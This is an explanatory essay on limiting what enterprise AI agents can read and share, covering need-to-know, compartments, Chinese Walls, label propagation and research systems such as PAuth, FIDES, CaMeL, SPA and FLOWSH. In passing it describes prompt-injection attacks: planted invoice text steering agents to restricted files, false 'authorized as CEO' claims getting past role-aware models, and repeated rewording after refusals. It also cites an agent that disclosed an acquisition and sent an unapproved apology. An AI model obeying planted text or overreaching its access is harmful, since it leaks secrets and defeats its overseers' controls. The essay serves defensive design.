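CoreView surveyed 279 people, 86% of them in the United States, for *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot*. It found that 66% of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential SharePoint data, and that 73% were concerned that AI was already surfacing sensitive information internally. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, describes the 73% as a share of the organisations that delayed or cancelled, so the figure should be treated with some care. A firm can delay Copilot for six months and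 then introduce it, so the high rate of delay in this survey is consistent with the high rate of adoption in the other.

CoreView also sells a product for this problem and advertises it in the announcement. Both companies gain if customers are worried, and both surveys record what managers believe, which may differ from what an audit would find. I trust the managers' admissions more than their stated fears, because they have little reason to invent files shared with "Everyone", while it is easy to say yes when asked about being "concerned".

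The usual remedy is to clean up permissions. Microsoft suggests an optional pilot that gives Copilot access to no more than 100 popular, low-risk sites. But cleanup takes staff time, and 63% of CoreView's respondents said they defer or limit access reviews for that reason. Even a perfect cleanup would only reduce the number of files the analyst can access from 40,000 to about 200. The Lyon fragments would remain accessible because finance uses those records.

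### Declaring the task in advance

To get closer to 12, the firm has to decide access task by task. A Silverlock task template, for instance, might open only three tables for ten minutes. If the agent finds halfway through that it needs a fourth, it can't widen its own grant, so someone has to authorise a new task.

This suits routine jobs such as reconciling ledgers. The analyst's question about the hiring freeze is harder, because the agent needs access to some records to find out which others it needs. It can't tell whether it needs purchase orders, for example, until it has read the notice and found no reason for the freeze there.

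Silverlock partly addresses this by learning from earlier runs. It proposes removing a permission if agents doing the same job never use it, and adding one if repeated denials cause the work to fail. A person reviews each proposal, and changes apply only to future tasks. The review matters because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine, and because an unused permission might be there for a rare emergency. The system has no earlier runs to learn from when a question is asked only once.

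An agent's credential, the digital key that proves what it may do, can expire when the task ends, so nobody can use it afterwards. This improves on employees' permissions, which often outlast the project that justified them. But expiry does little to limit what happens during the task, since an agent can read many files in ten minutes.

### Purposes and owners

A firm can avoid naming files in advance by writing rules about purposes. Each kind of data has a list of permitted purposes, and each request comes with a purpose. An analyst who pays salaries, plans budgets and chooses suppliers might be allowed to use payroll records for the first two jobs but not the third. This eases the circular problem, because the firm needs to know only what kind of work the agent is doing.

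Judging need-to-know by the task can allow broad access. Budget planning, for example, could plausibly justify access to all four Lyon fragments. American defence officials faced a similar difficulty when considering access by role. In *Joint Statement for the Record*, Takai and Ferguson (2011) told the Senate that such controls could keep a financial analyst out of most intelligence data, but that a general intelligence analyst would still need "enormous amounts of data". They expected trouble both in defining the many roles and in deciding what people in each role should see.

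If the agent fills in the purpose field, a planted instruction can change what it writes. The firm would do better to take the purpose from something the agent can't edit, such as the budgeting application where the analyst typed her question.

Requiring approval from the data's owner involves someone who knows the material. The government uses this sparingly. Under the executive order, an agency that receives classified information from another may pass it to a third agency whose staff meet the access conditions, unless the originator has marked it as requiring prior authorisation. A firm could do the same by letting owners mark the few files they want to be asked about. The agent could then search first and request access once it had found something, which suits exploratory work.

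But many files have no real owner. Syskit reports that more than nine in ten organisations have workspaces nobody owns, and that only 16% have data ownership that works in practice. Owners also get tired of being asked, and if an agent sends 30 requests a day, most will start clicking "approve" without reading the reasons the agent wrote. In the Lyon case, the owners of the bookings, travel records, purchase orders and staff notices would each see a harmless request from finance.

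### Deriving access from the request

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, try to derive an agent's permissions from the user's own words. OAuth is the standard way to let one online service act for you on another. It can let an agent make bank transfers, but the usual permission doesn't fix the amount or the recipient, so an agent that should pay Bob $100 could pay someone else $5,000. Under their proposal, PAuth, a request authorises exactly the operations needed to carry it out.

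Suppose a user writes, "If my Citi balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account."

1. The user signs the text so that the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. At Chase, a language model translates the text into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts the one call that Chase should expect, which is a transfer to Citi of balance ÷ 4, provided that the balance exceeds $1,000.
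3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a signed record of where the number came from.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches the record. Chase checks the signature, confirms that 1,200 > 1,000 and 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300, and makes the payment.

If planted text had caused the agent to request $301 or name another recipient, the call wouldn't match and Chase would ask the user. The same text can't mislead the model at Chase, because that model receives only the signed request and descriptions of the available tools.

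Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for instance by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. It let all 100 tasks through without interrupting the user, but only after the researchers had rewritten the vague ones. With the original wording, 71 tasks passed and 29 went back to the user for approval. One original task asked the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" on Slack, with the details in a message from Bob to Alice. The rewritten version gives the colleague's name, Dora, along with her email address and two channels.

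Those 29 tasks give a rough measure of the circular problem. Someone has to read Bob's message before anyone can write Dora's name into the request. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent look up such details first, add them to the request and have the user confirm the new text. This is reasonable for payments and invitations, where the dangerous step comes after the lookup, but for a retrieval agent the lookup itself is often the dangerous step.

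I suspect 71% is also too high for office research, because the benchmark's tasks are mostly clear, while a question like "Why has hiring stopped?" names no file, table or person. PAuth assumes that the request is unambiguous and that the user reviews it carefully. It also sends the request to every server involved, so if the deal team asked an agent to value the competitor in Lyon, anyone reading those servers' logs would learn the secret.

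PAuth seems most useful once an agent has found its answer and is about to act on it. For example, it could restrict an email to the recipient the analyst named. I don't see how it could choose her 12 files.

### Letting the agent judge its own need

An agent could decide for itself which files it needs. It is in some ways the best-informed judge, since it has read the first few files and can tell what they left out. But one more file might always improve the answer, so an agent trained to give good answers will tend to decide it needs more. An instruction planted in the supplier's invoice could also convince the agent that it must check the executives' itinerary before the firm can approve payment. For this reason, Silverlock would use an agent's apparent intent to assess risk but never to enforce a boundary.

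The firm could instead use a separate model as the judge. That model would see the user's original question and a description of the requested file, but none of the text the agent had retrieved, so the invoice couldn't influence it. But it also wouldn't know what the agent had learned. A request for executives' travel records looks unrelated to a hiring freeze unless the judge knows about the data room and the lawyers. In the Lyon case, the judge would probably refuse the request, which would protect the secret. But if an auditor were tracing a fraud from one system to the next, the same kind of refusal could end a legitimate inquiry.

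An ordinary program should therefore set the outer limit on access, using permissions and a purpose that the agent can't change. A model can then narrow access within that limit. If the model makes a mistake, the agent may get too little or too much, but it can't get more than the rules allow.

### Too little sharing and too much

The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 2001, found the circular problem among human analysts. It objected that need-to-know works only if officials can tell beforehand who will need a piece of information. In January 2000, the National Security Agency (NSA) had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers. The agency hadn't distributed it and would have provided it on request, but nobody asked. The commission also blamed incentives, since officials could be punished for sharing too much but not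 for sharing too little. It wanted a "need-to-share" culture.

This is strong evidence that need-to-know can keep vital information from people who would have used it. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens, because the commission started from a disaster and worked backwards, and the disasters that secrecy prevented are hard to count. It also supports wide searching more clearly than wide reading. The Hazmi information was available to anyone who thought to ask, and an agent that searched widely might have prompted someone to ask.

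Companies face a smaller version of the same problem. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that hiding sites from search and Copilot leads to "inaccurate or incomplete results". A user may not notice, since an answer based on nine of the 12 necessary files can read as smoothly as one based on all of them.

After 2001 the American government shared more information, and the disclosures by Chelsea Manning, an army private, showed the danger of sharing too much. In practice, a clearance had replaced need-to-know on SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for Secret information. SIPRNet had between 400,000 and 500,000 military users, according to Takai and Ferguson. A search could return links from any connected agency that gave the user access. HuffPost reported from Manning's trial that the State Department put its diplomatic cables on the network with almost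 no limits on their use and relied on the military's background checks.

Senator Susan Collins said that Manning took some 260,000 cables and 90,000 intelligence reports, speaking at a 2011 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (*Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks*, 2012). She complained that officials had failed to notice more than a quarter of a million downloads in under two months. That is over 4,000 a day, far more than anyone could read for a task, and even a very generous download limit would have caught it. In *WikiLeaks*, the security expert Bruce Schneier was unsurprised that so many people could open the cables, because no one can know beforehand what information people will need for their jobs, but he was surprised by the lack of logs showing who had opened them.

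The leak also led to less sharing. The State Department cut SIPRNet off from its cable database, and a former official, Susan Swart, testified that tightening access had undone the benefits the system was meant to provide, according to Reuters (2013). Firms that let agents search everything risk the same reaction, because the easiest response to an embarrassing leak is to switch the agent off.

The two failures call for different remedies, and a firm can apply both. Analysts missed the Hazmi information because they didn't know to ask for it, and Manning was able to copy an entire archive without giving a reason. The commission proposed that agencies first circulate each report in its most shareable form, without the sources and methods behind it. Users could then ask for more, and the network would apply its access rules and record each query.

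An agent could work in the same two stages, first searching short descriptions of files across the firm, then requesting the full text of the ones it needs for the task. Software would check the purpose of each request, owners would decide on requests for files they had marked, and a cap of perhaps 50 files would be well above the analyst's 12. A firm can restrict its most damaging files more tightly than an intelligence agency can, because an analyst who lacks one can usually ask a colleague, and lives seldom depend on it.

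This makes the circular problem easier, since the agent can learn that a file exists before anyone decides whether to let the agent read it. But the descriptions can also leak secrets. Brenda would learn most of what mattered from the title "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share". The firm would have to leave such files out of the catalogue, and then someone with a good reason to ask for them might never know they exist, as with the NSA's information about Hazmi.

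## Compartments in indexes, memory and teams of agents

Judging need-to-know for each task takes effort. For the files that would do the most damage if leaked, a firm can make much of that judgment in advance. For example, it can list everyone who works on the Lyon purchase, put all the information about the purchase into a compartment called Lyon, and keep everyone else out. The locked deal folder already does this for the original papers. But an agent's software also copies those papers into an index, saves answers drawn from them and passes summaries to other agents, and the folder's access list doesn't apply to any of these.

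### Levels, departments and roles

NIST, the American standards agency, defines compartmentalization in its glossary as a "nonhierarchical grouping of information" that controls access more finely than levels alone. Unlike levels, compartments aren't ranked, so access to the Lyon compartment doesn't include access to the Payroll compartment.

A compartment is a group of facts, and the people allowed to see them can come from several departments. The Lyon compartment might be open to two lawyers, three people from finance and someone from IT, but closed to everyone else in those departments, including the managers.

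Roles come closer, but adding a role to a file lets more people read it, while adding a compartment restricts it further. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) defines a person's access under role-based control as the union of what each of their roles permits. Suppose a memo describes how the purchase will change executives' pay. If the firm opens the memo to both the deal role and the payroll role, a payroll clerk can read it without belonging to the deal team. If the firm instead puts the memo in both the Lyon and Payroll compartments, a reader needs admission to both.

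Sandhu (1996) also notes that organisations can revise role rules as their needs change, while classic label systems exist to make information flow in one direction. A role might let someone read the memo and then post it in an open folder, which a label system would block.

### Which label dominates

Under the dominance rule from the Bell-LaPadula scheme, a reader needs both a high enough level and all of the file's compartments.

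| Reader's label | File's label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret, {Lyon} | Secret, {Lyon} | The reader's label dominates, so the reader may open the file |
| Secret, {Lyon} | Secret, {Lyon, Payroll} | The reader lacks Payroll and may not open the file |
| Top Secret, {Lyon} | Secret, {Payroll} | Neither label dominates the other, so the reader may not open the file |

In the last case, the reader's level is higher than it needs to be, but the reader isn't in the right compartment. A payroll officer with the label Secret, {Payroll} couldn't open the deal team's Top Secret papers either. Compartments allow two people to each have access to papers the other can't read, which is impossible with levels alone because one of them can always read everything the other can.

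*Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) explains that these labels form a lattice, so any two labels have a lowest label that dominates both. For the Top Secret Lyon papers and the Secret payroll file, that label is Top Secret, {Lyon, Payroll}.

The number of possible labels doubles with each added compartment, because a file can be either in or out of it. Ten compartments give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets. With four levels, counting Unclassified, that makes 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 labels. Twenty compartments would give more than four million.

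In practice, people use very few of the possible combinations of levels and compartments. Sandhu describes a military system with four levels and eight compartments that used 21 of its 1,024 possible labels. Officials presumably created a combination only when a project needed it. An agent that draws on several sources can create new combinations that nobody asked for.

### Where to build the wall

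A separate index for each compartment gives the clearest separation, because a search on the analyst's behalf never touches the Lyon passages. The usual objection is that separate indexes take more storage. When Zhong and colleagues built an index for every role, the indexes took up 27 times as much storage as one shared index, because the software had to copy each document into the index of every role that could read it.

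Compartments avoid this duplication. Each file has exactly one label, so a firm can build one index per label, store each file once and search every index whose label the reader's own label dominates. The military system would need 21 indexes. But searches are slower for people with many compartments, because the software has to check more indexes.

Researchers have also found more efficient arrangements for roles. HoneyBee, a system by Zhong and colleagues, copies only some of the documents. It took 1.4 times the storage of a shared index and made searches up to six times faster than filtering a shared index. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, group documents into blocks according to exactly which roles may read them, then copy some blocks and merge others to fit a storage budget. Their method was roughly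 nine to 43 times faster than HoneyBee when each query came from a single role. But a merged block contains passages that some of the roles searching it aren't allowed to read, so a filter still has to remove them. A firm might accept that for sales reports but keep the Lyon papers out of any merged block.

The firm can also filter before the search. The database then uses the reader's label as a search condition, so forbidden passages never take up places in the results. Arceo and Narsing recommend this method because recall stays perfect however large the index grows. They also say the check should run on the firm's server. A check in the user's own application stopped every leak in their tests too, but someone could tamper with the application to skip the check. Running the agent's whole loop on the server added about three seconds to each answer.

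Filtering after the search wastes many of the results. Suppose a search returns ten hits and each has an 80% chance of being restricted. On average, 10 × 0.2 = 2 hits survive the filter. The chance that none survives is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. If the software fetches 50 hits instead, ten survive on average, but there are still fewer than ten 44% of the time.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that each hit is restricted independently. When a question comes close to a secret, most of the best matches come from the secret's compartment. The analyst might get ten good results about parking and none about Lyon, even if the index contains a press article about the city that she is allowed to read.

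Databases need the check even earlier. If an agent asks a payroll database for total salaries, no filter can take the restricted salaries out of the finished sum. Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, compared an agent that ran its queries directly with one that checked the rules first. On 21 questions about invented data, violations fell from seven to zero, and both agents were equally accurate on the questions they chose to answer. The study is very small, and Ahmed gave both agents the same ready-made interpretation of each question, whereas a real agent would have to interpret the questions itself.

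Ahmed also warns about clarifying questions. If the analyst asks about "the Lyon project", an agent might ask whether she means the office lease or the acquisition. The software therefore has to apply her permissions to the list of options before showing it to her.

### Asking the model to respect roles

The last option is to tell the model who is asking and rely on it to refuse. Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, trained fairly small models to do this for invented organisations with 20 roles. Half of the test requests should have been refused. The best model reached 90% accuracy but granted 18.9% of those it should have refused.

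The models turned away nearly everyone whose role didn't exist in the organisation, but on average they turned away only about 70% of real employees who asked for someone else's material. The second result is more worrying because the finance analyst is a real employee.

Almheiri and colleagues also put false claims before some requests, such as "I'm authorized as CEO to ask this". A model without special training resisted 70% of these attempts, and one trained on similar tricks resisted 87%. If attempts were independent, someone who tried five times against the better model would succeed with probability

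1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50

Real attempts aren't independent, but people can learn from each refusal and reword the next request.

*ARBITER* has a general-purpose model check both the question and the answer. Its test used Dungeons & Dragons spells, with character classes in place of jobs, so a wizard could ask about Fireball but not Cure Wounds. *ARBITER* reached 85% accuracy, while a simple filter that matched the user's role to tags on each document scored 91%.

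The difference in leaks is larger than that gap suggests. The published precision and recall imply that *ARBITER* let through roughly 23 of the 261 forbidden questions, while the simple filter let through about five. Both also withheld about a quarter of the answers they should have given. The simple filter's few leaks presumably came from what the model had learned about the game in training. A public model wouldn't leak an unannounced purchase in Lyon this way unless the firm had fine-tuned it on the deal papers.

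Today's best models would probably do better than the small ones in these tests. But compartments are a hard case because a reader must satisfy several conditions at once. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a benchmark on which GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled to follow several interacting access rules.

Even a much better model gives a weaker kind of protection than a search filter, because the restricted passage is often still in the model's context when it refuses. A reworded request might get the model to reveal the passage, or the model might include it in a later summary or tool call. A passage that the search never returned can't leak from the context. Trained refusal is still worth having as a second layer, for instance when a file has the wrong label and the filter lets it through.

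### Copies in vectors, caches and memory

Restricting access to the original files doesn't protect the copies that the software makes of them. Locking the deal folder, for example, achieves little if every IT contractor can download the index, because an attacker can decode the vectors in it. The vectors and their backups therefore need the same label as the passages they came from.

Caches are a simpler risk. To save time and money, software may store an answer and reuse it when someone asks a similar question. Suppose a lawyer on the deal team asks why hiring has stopped in the division and gets an answer that mentions the purchase. Later, the analyst asks the same thing. If the cache matches questions only by their wording, she gets the lawyer's answer without a permission check, because the agent doesn't run a search.

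Arceo and Narsing propose storing cached results and old conversations separately for each group and checking permissions again at every turn, although their experiments don't measure leaks of this kind. Storing a label with each answer would allow more reuse. The software could give a saved answer about parking to anyone whose label dominates the answer's label, and give the lawyer's answer only to people in Lyon.

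Long-term memory is harder to control because its purpose is to carry information from one task to the next. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to save an invoice's details on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. An attacker has put a false account number in the invoice, but it does no harm until Tuesday. Secrets can spread the same way. An agent might take notes on a Lyon paper for a lawyer on Monday, then use them to answer the analyst on Tuesday without opening the paper again.

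SPA stores each result with its label and restores the label whenever a later task uses the result. A model plans the whole task from short descriptions of the stored items, without seeing their contents. Ordinary software then checks the plan before the agent carries out any of it. This is a form of information-flow control, which tracks labels through a computation and checks them before anything leaves it.

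Girrens and Wang tested SPA on tasks that ran over several requests. Planted instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time, but the label checks cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%. Few firms would accept an agent that fails two tasks in three. Most of the loss came from a second set of labels that mark data as untrustworthy, so checks for secrecy alone would probably block fewer ordinary tasks. A firm would also have to protect the descriptions, since a description like "valuation of the Lyon target" would reveal the purchase.

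### Agents that report to other agents

Firms often give larger jobs to a team of agents, in which an orchestrating agent divides the work and combines the other agents' reports. Suppose the chief executive asks for a briefing on the Lyon purchase. One agent reads the deal papers, another reads payroll records, and a third reads about a lawsuit in the Litigation compartment. Each stays within its own compartment, but the orchestrator's context ends up with information from all three.

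The dominance rule requires the orchestrator to be admitted to all three compartments. "No writing down" then allows it to write only to places whose labels include all three. It can brief the chief executive, but it can't send the payroll agent a follow-up question, because the question might reveal something about Lyon or the lawsuit. The firm could have the orchestrator send all its instructions before it reads any reports, but then the orchestrator couldn't change them if a report contained something unexpected.

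*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 case in which a startup's agent told an outside party about a possible acquisition, then sent an apology that nobody had approved. The paper also warns that agents run by the same company may combine information improperly even if each agent uses it properly.

Banks have long kept their deal teams apart from their traders for this reason, and *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) suggests that AI tools simply follow the same separation. This works when a tool serves one division but is harder with a team of agents. In an example in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), one agent may read a deal room and another may send messages to a trading desk. Both actions are allowed, and the rules are broken only if something from the deal room reaches the traders. A log of what each agent opened and sent can't show whether that happened. A record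 of where each piece of text came from could, but it may lose track of the source when an agent summarises what it has read.

Preventing the mixture is easier than tracing it afterwards. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends keeping a separate context for each task and each person served, and giving agents only information they may pass on. It also suggests placeholders. An orchestrator could write "the offer is [price]", and a trusted program would fill in the number only if the recipient may see it. This works for an agent that only has to copy the price into a letter, but an orchestrator that never sees the price can't advise on whether the firm can afford it.

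### The Chinese Wall

Some secrets are dangerous only when the same person also knows a rival's. A consultant who has read one oil company's plans, for example, shouldn't advise its competitor, however trustworthy she is. Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) turned this practice of financial firms into a rule for computers.

Their scheme groups files by company, and groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes, such as banks or oil companies. The system also records every file that each person has read. A person may open a new file only if, for each file already read, one of these is true:

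- the new file concerns the same company;
- the new file's company belongs to a different class.

A new consultant can open any file first. If she opens one on Oil Company A, she can still read about Bank A, but she can never open a file on Oil Company B. Had she started with Oil Company B, she would have lost access to Oil Company A instead. Her own first choice determines what she can read later, whereas with ordinary compartments someone decides in advance who belongs to each one.

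The rule can leave a firm short of staff. A class with five carmakers needs at least five analysts. If all five also choose to read about Oil Company A, nobody is left to advise Oil Company B.

Brewer and Nash also restrict writing. Suppose Ines can read about Oil Company A and Bank A, and Karl can read about Oil Company B and Bank A. If Ines copied Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's file, Karl could read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore let people write to a company's file only if they can't read confidential material about any other company.

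Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, objected that a consultant with two clients would then be unable to write anything. He therefore treated the person and her programs separately. Her own label rises as she reads about more companies and never falls. Each program she runs has a fixed label and obeys the Bell-LaPadula rules. She can work on the bank in one session and the oil company in another, and neither program can carry information between them. She could still pass on secrets by telephone, but Sandhu argued that no computer system can prevent that.

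### Whether an agent can forget

Suppose one team at an investment bank is advising the invented firm on its purchase in Lyon, while another team advises a rival bidder, and both use the same agent. If the agent counts as a single reader, then once it opens a file for one client, it can never open the other client's files.

A permanent bar makes sense for people because they can't forget on request. A language model's weights normally stay the same while it answers questions, so once the software deletes the context, the model itself keeps none of it. Under Sandhu's approach, the bank could treat each run of the agent as a new program with its own label. Clearing the agent's memory could then restore its access.

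The clearing has to cover everything the next run could read, including long-term memory, cached answers, files the agent wrote and reports it sent to an orchestrator. Telling the model to disregard the first client's papers isn't enough. Replacing a long conversation with a summary, as many agents do to save space, isn't enough either, because the summary might include the offer price.

Clearing the agent's history also doesn't erase what a person learned from its answers. Brewer and Nash warn against counting each pairing of a user with a program as a separate reader, because one person could then open two rivals' files by using two programs. A banker could ask the agent about the invented firm's offer, then start a fresh run and ask about the rival's. The second run would have a clean history, but the banker would know both offers. The bank needs to check the banker's reading record as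 well as the agent's before opening each file.

Brewer and Nash make an exception for sanitised information, which anyone may see because the companies it came from have been disguised. They assume that nobody can work out the source. That may be true of an average across a whole industry, but it isn't true of an average of two bids, because anyone who knows one bid can use the average to calculate the other.

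The bank may also have to convince a regulator that it enforced the wall between its clients. According to Brewer and Nash, a firm in some countries can defend itself against charges of insider dealing by proving that it enforced the policy. That would be difficult to prove for an agent whose memory was cleared between clients, because the bank would have to show that the deletion missed nothing. A better approach would be to start a separate run for each client, with separate storage that never contains the other client's data.

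## What label an agent's answer should carry

A bank that starts a separate run of its agent for each client controls what the agent reads, but it still has to decide who may read the agent's answers. The same problem arises at the invented firm when a lawyer on the deal team asks for a progress report on the purchase, and the agent draws on a Secret memo in the Lyon compartment, a Confidential staff notice and a newspaper article. The lawyer might then email the report, save it in a shared folder or pass it to another agent. Unless the report has a label, the software has no basis for allowing or blocking any of these.

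### How officials mark a new document

Derivative classification covers any new document that copies, paraphrases or restates classified information. Under Obama's order, the writer has four things to do:

1. She starts each portion with a marking such as (U) for unclassified, (C) for Confidential or (S) for Secret, taken from the source passages she used.
2. She marks the whole document with the highest level found in any portion.
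3. She identifies herself and lists her sources, so that a later reader can check the markings.
4. She copies the declassification date from whichever source stays classified longest.

An official writing the lawyer's report would mark the paragraph from the newspaper (U), the one from the staff notice (C) and the one from the memo (S), with the Lyon compartment added. The whole report would be Secret and in the Lyon compartment. A colleague outside the compartment couldn't receive it, but anyone on the deal team could see which paragraph to cut before sharing the rest. Under the order, writers should put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum where practicable, so that the main text can circulate more widely.

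Portion marking also keeps new documents from picking up restrictions they don't need. A writer who uses only an unclassified paragraph from a Secret report can usually leave her own text unclassified, but she has to know which paragraph she used.

### Combining labels in software

Software usually labels an answer by what the model had in front of it, whether or not the model used it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe the default. If an answer comes from a context holding the items d₁ to dₙ, its label is

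ℓ(answer) = ℓ(d₁) ⊔ ℓ(d₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(dₙ)

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the lowest label that dominates both. With levels and compartments, the answer takes the highest level and every compartment found among its sources. Some systems instead label data with a list of permitted readers, and the join keeps only the names that appear on every list. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one file and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read an answer drawn from both.

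The same systems often track trust as well, so that text from an outside invoice makes everything derived from it untrusted. *APPA* (2026), a design for labeling an agent's data, writes the two together. If R is the set of permitted readers and t the degree of trust, then

(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

Each new source the agent reads can tighten the answer's label but never loosen it. Officials in real doubt about a classification level are supposed to choose the lower one, whereas this rule always favors the higher one.

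Even so, it wouldn't restrict the analyst's answer about the hiring freeze, because it can't detect when a set is more sensitive than any of its parts.

### Label creep

Suppose 2% of a firm's passages are restricted, and an agent reads 40 passages drawn independently. The chance that at least one is restricted is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

so the software would restrict 55% of the agent's answers. This drift of derived texts towards the most restrictive label is called label creep, and it gets worse the more an agent reads.

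| Passages read | Answers restricted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 40 | 55% |
| 100 | 87% |

Saved answers add to the problem. Suppose the firm keeps them in the same index until they make up a tenth of it, and 55% of them are restricted. The restricted share of the index rises from 2% to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 55% = 7.3%. If an agent reads 40 passages for each answer, 95% of its answers would then be restricted, even though nobody had added any new secrets.

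Restricted passages cluster around a few projects, so real searches don't draw passages independently. If the 40 passages always shared one label, only 2% of answers would be restricted. The true figure is probably well below 55%, but a firm would have to measure it on its own data.

When an answer's label is too strict, the usual remedy is to ask a person to approve its release, and people tire of these requests. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests pile up. An overly strict label adds to these requests, so it can end up protecting very little.

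### Why a finer label is hard to justify

If an ordinary program adds two salaries, its code shows that the total depends only on those two numbers. A language model has no such code to inspect. It computes each word from all the text in its context, so any of that text may affect the answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating the influence of different sources inside a model as an unsolved research problem.

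If the firm asks the model to list its sources, as an official does, the list could be wrong, because the model produces it in the same way as the rest of the answer. Someone could also plant text in a source instructing the model to leave that source out.

A secret can also shape an answer without appearing in it. Suppose an agent has read in a restricted memo that a division will close next year, and a manager asks how long the division's new office lease should be. The agent recommends 12 months. The answer repeats no words from the memo, and the agent could honestly cite only market data on rents, but the manager may well guess the reason.

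To justify a lower label, the firm must either keep the restricted passage away from the model that writes the answer or estimate how much the passage influenced the answer. Keeping the passage away can support a guarantee if the labels are correct.

### Hiding data from the planner

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that hides data from the planner, the model that decides what the agent does next. Suppose the lawyer asks an agent to send Tom her three latest project emails.

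1. The planner requests the emails.
2. The software sees that their label is stricter than the label of the planner's context. It stores them under a name such as "emails_1" and shows the planner only the name.
3. The planner asks to send "emails_1" to Tom.
4. The software replaces the name with the text, checks that Tom may read it and sends the message.

The planner's context keeps its old label because the emails never entered it. If the lawyer wants a summary instead, a second model, which has no tools, writes one, and the summary inherits the emails' label. The planner can also open the emails itself, but its context then takes on their label for the rest of the task.

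FIDES can also limit what the second model returns to the planner, for example to a yes or no on whether any email mentions a delay. The label then records that the result holds at most one bit of information, and a firm can choose to let such small results through. This is a deliberate exception to the guarantee, and the firm needs to limit the number of questions because 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities.

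Costa and colleagues proved that tracking labels this way can enforce explicit secrecy, meaning that restricted data doesn't itself flow anywhere it isn't allowed. The proof doesn't cover what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools or their order. Preventing such inferences would mean forbidding almost any outside action once the agent had read a secret, which they considered too restrictive.

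CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from data more strictly. One model turns the user's request into a complete program before seeing any results. A second model reads the documents but can't change the program. According to Girrens and Wang, each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and the software checks that record against each tool's policy. Someone has to write these policies, and the guarantee depends on their quality.

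Like a task template, CaMeL's fixed program does not suit an open question such as the analyst's well. FIDES can handle such a question, but only by opening the data, and the answer then carries the stricter label.

The first results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions. It completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, than a basic agent under the same security rules. But task completion was up to 30% lower for FIDES and CaMeL than for agents without such rules.

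Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair, because a firm wouldn't let an unprotected agent send messages or move money without asking someone. They counted only the AgentDojo tasks that an agent finished without needing human approval. With the model o3-mini, a basic agent finished 24.3%, the same agent with label tracking 35.5%, and FIDES 50.1%. Their system, Prudentia, reached 59.1% by telling the planner about the labels and rules so it could avoid breaking them.

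Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for untrusted text. If an email contains ten tasks, the user approves the email once instead of each of the ten actions. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users lower the label on a secret in the same way, because whether that is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

### Marking an answer in parts

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, stores labels with an agent's saved results and also has a rough counterpart to portion marking. Before showing an answer, it checks each item separately to see whether the reader may see it. It replaces any item the reader may not see with a redaction marker and shows the rest.

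Each item's label covers both its contents and the decisions that led to it. If a confidential budget figure determines whether the agent writes a paragraph, that paragraph becomes confidential even if all its words are public. If the plan set the length of the 12-month lease by checking whether the division was due to close, the lease would also carry the label of the closure information.

Labeling an answer in parts could greatly reduce how much of it label creep restricts. Suppose an agent writes eight paragraphs, each in a fresh context with five of the 40 passages. The chance that a given paragraph is restricted is 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%, so on average the reader loses fewer than one of the eight paragraphs. The answer as a whole would still be restricted 55% of the time, but most of it could circulate. However, no paragraph could connect facts from two groups of passages, and people often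 use an agent to make such connections.

SPA's results don't show how well this would work in an office. On AgentDojo tasks with a single request, turning on the label checks cut successful attacks from 0.4% to zero and completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. As in the longer tasks, though, most of the drop in completed tasks came from the labels for untrusted data.

### Labels that stay with files

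Many agents work through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. One command can start others and open files that don't appear in its text, so software can't reliably predict what it will read. Kim and colleagues' FLOWSH monitors each command as it runs. It combines the label of the agent's context with the labels of every file the command opens and every server the command contacts. It holds back file changes until it has checked them, and it checks each network request before sending it.

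FLOWSH stores the resulting label with any file that the command writes, so an agent that opens the file later inherits the restriction, even in a new conversation. File names have their own labels, so a name that reveals sensitive information, such as "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share", can be restricted too.

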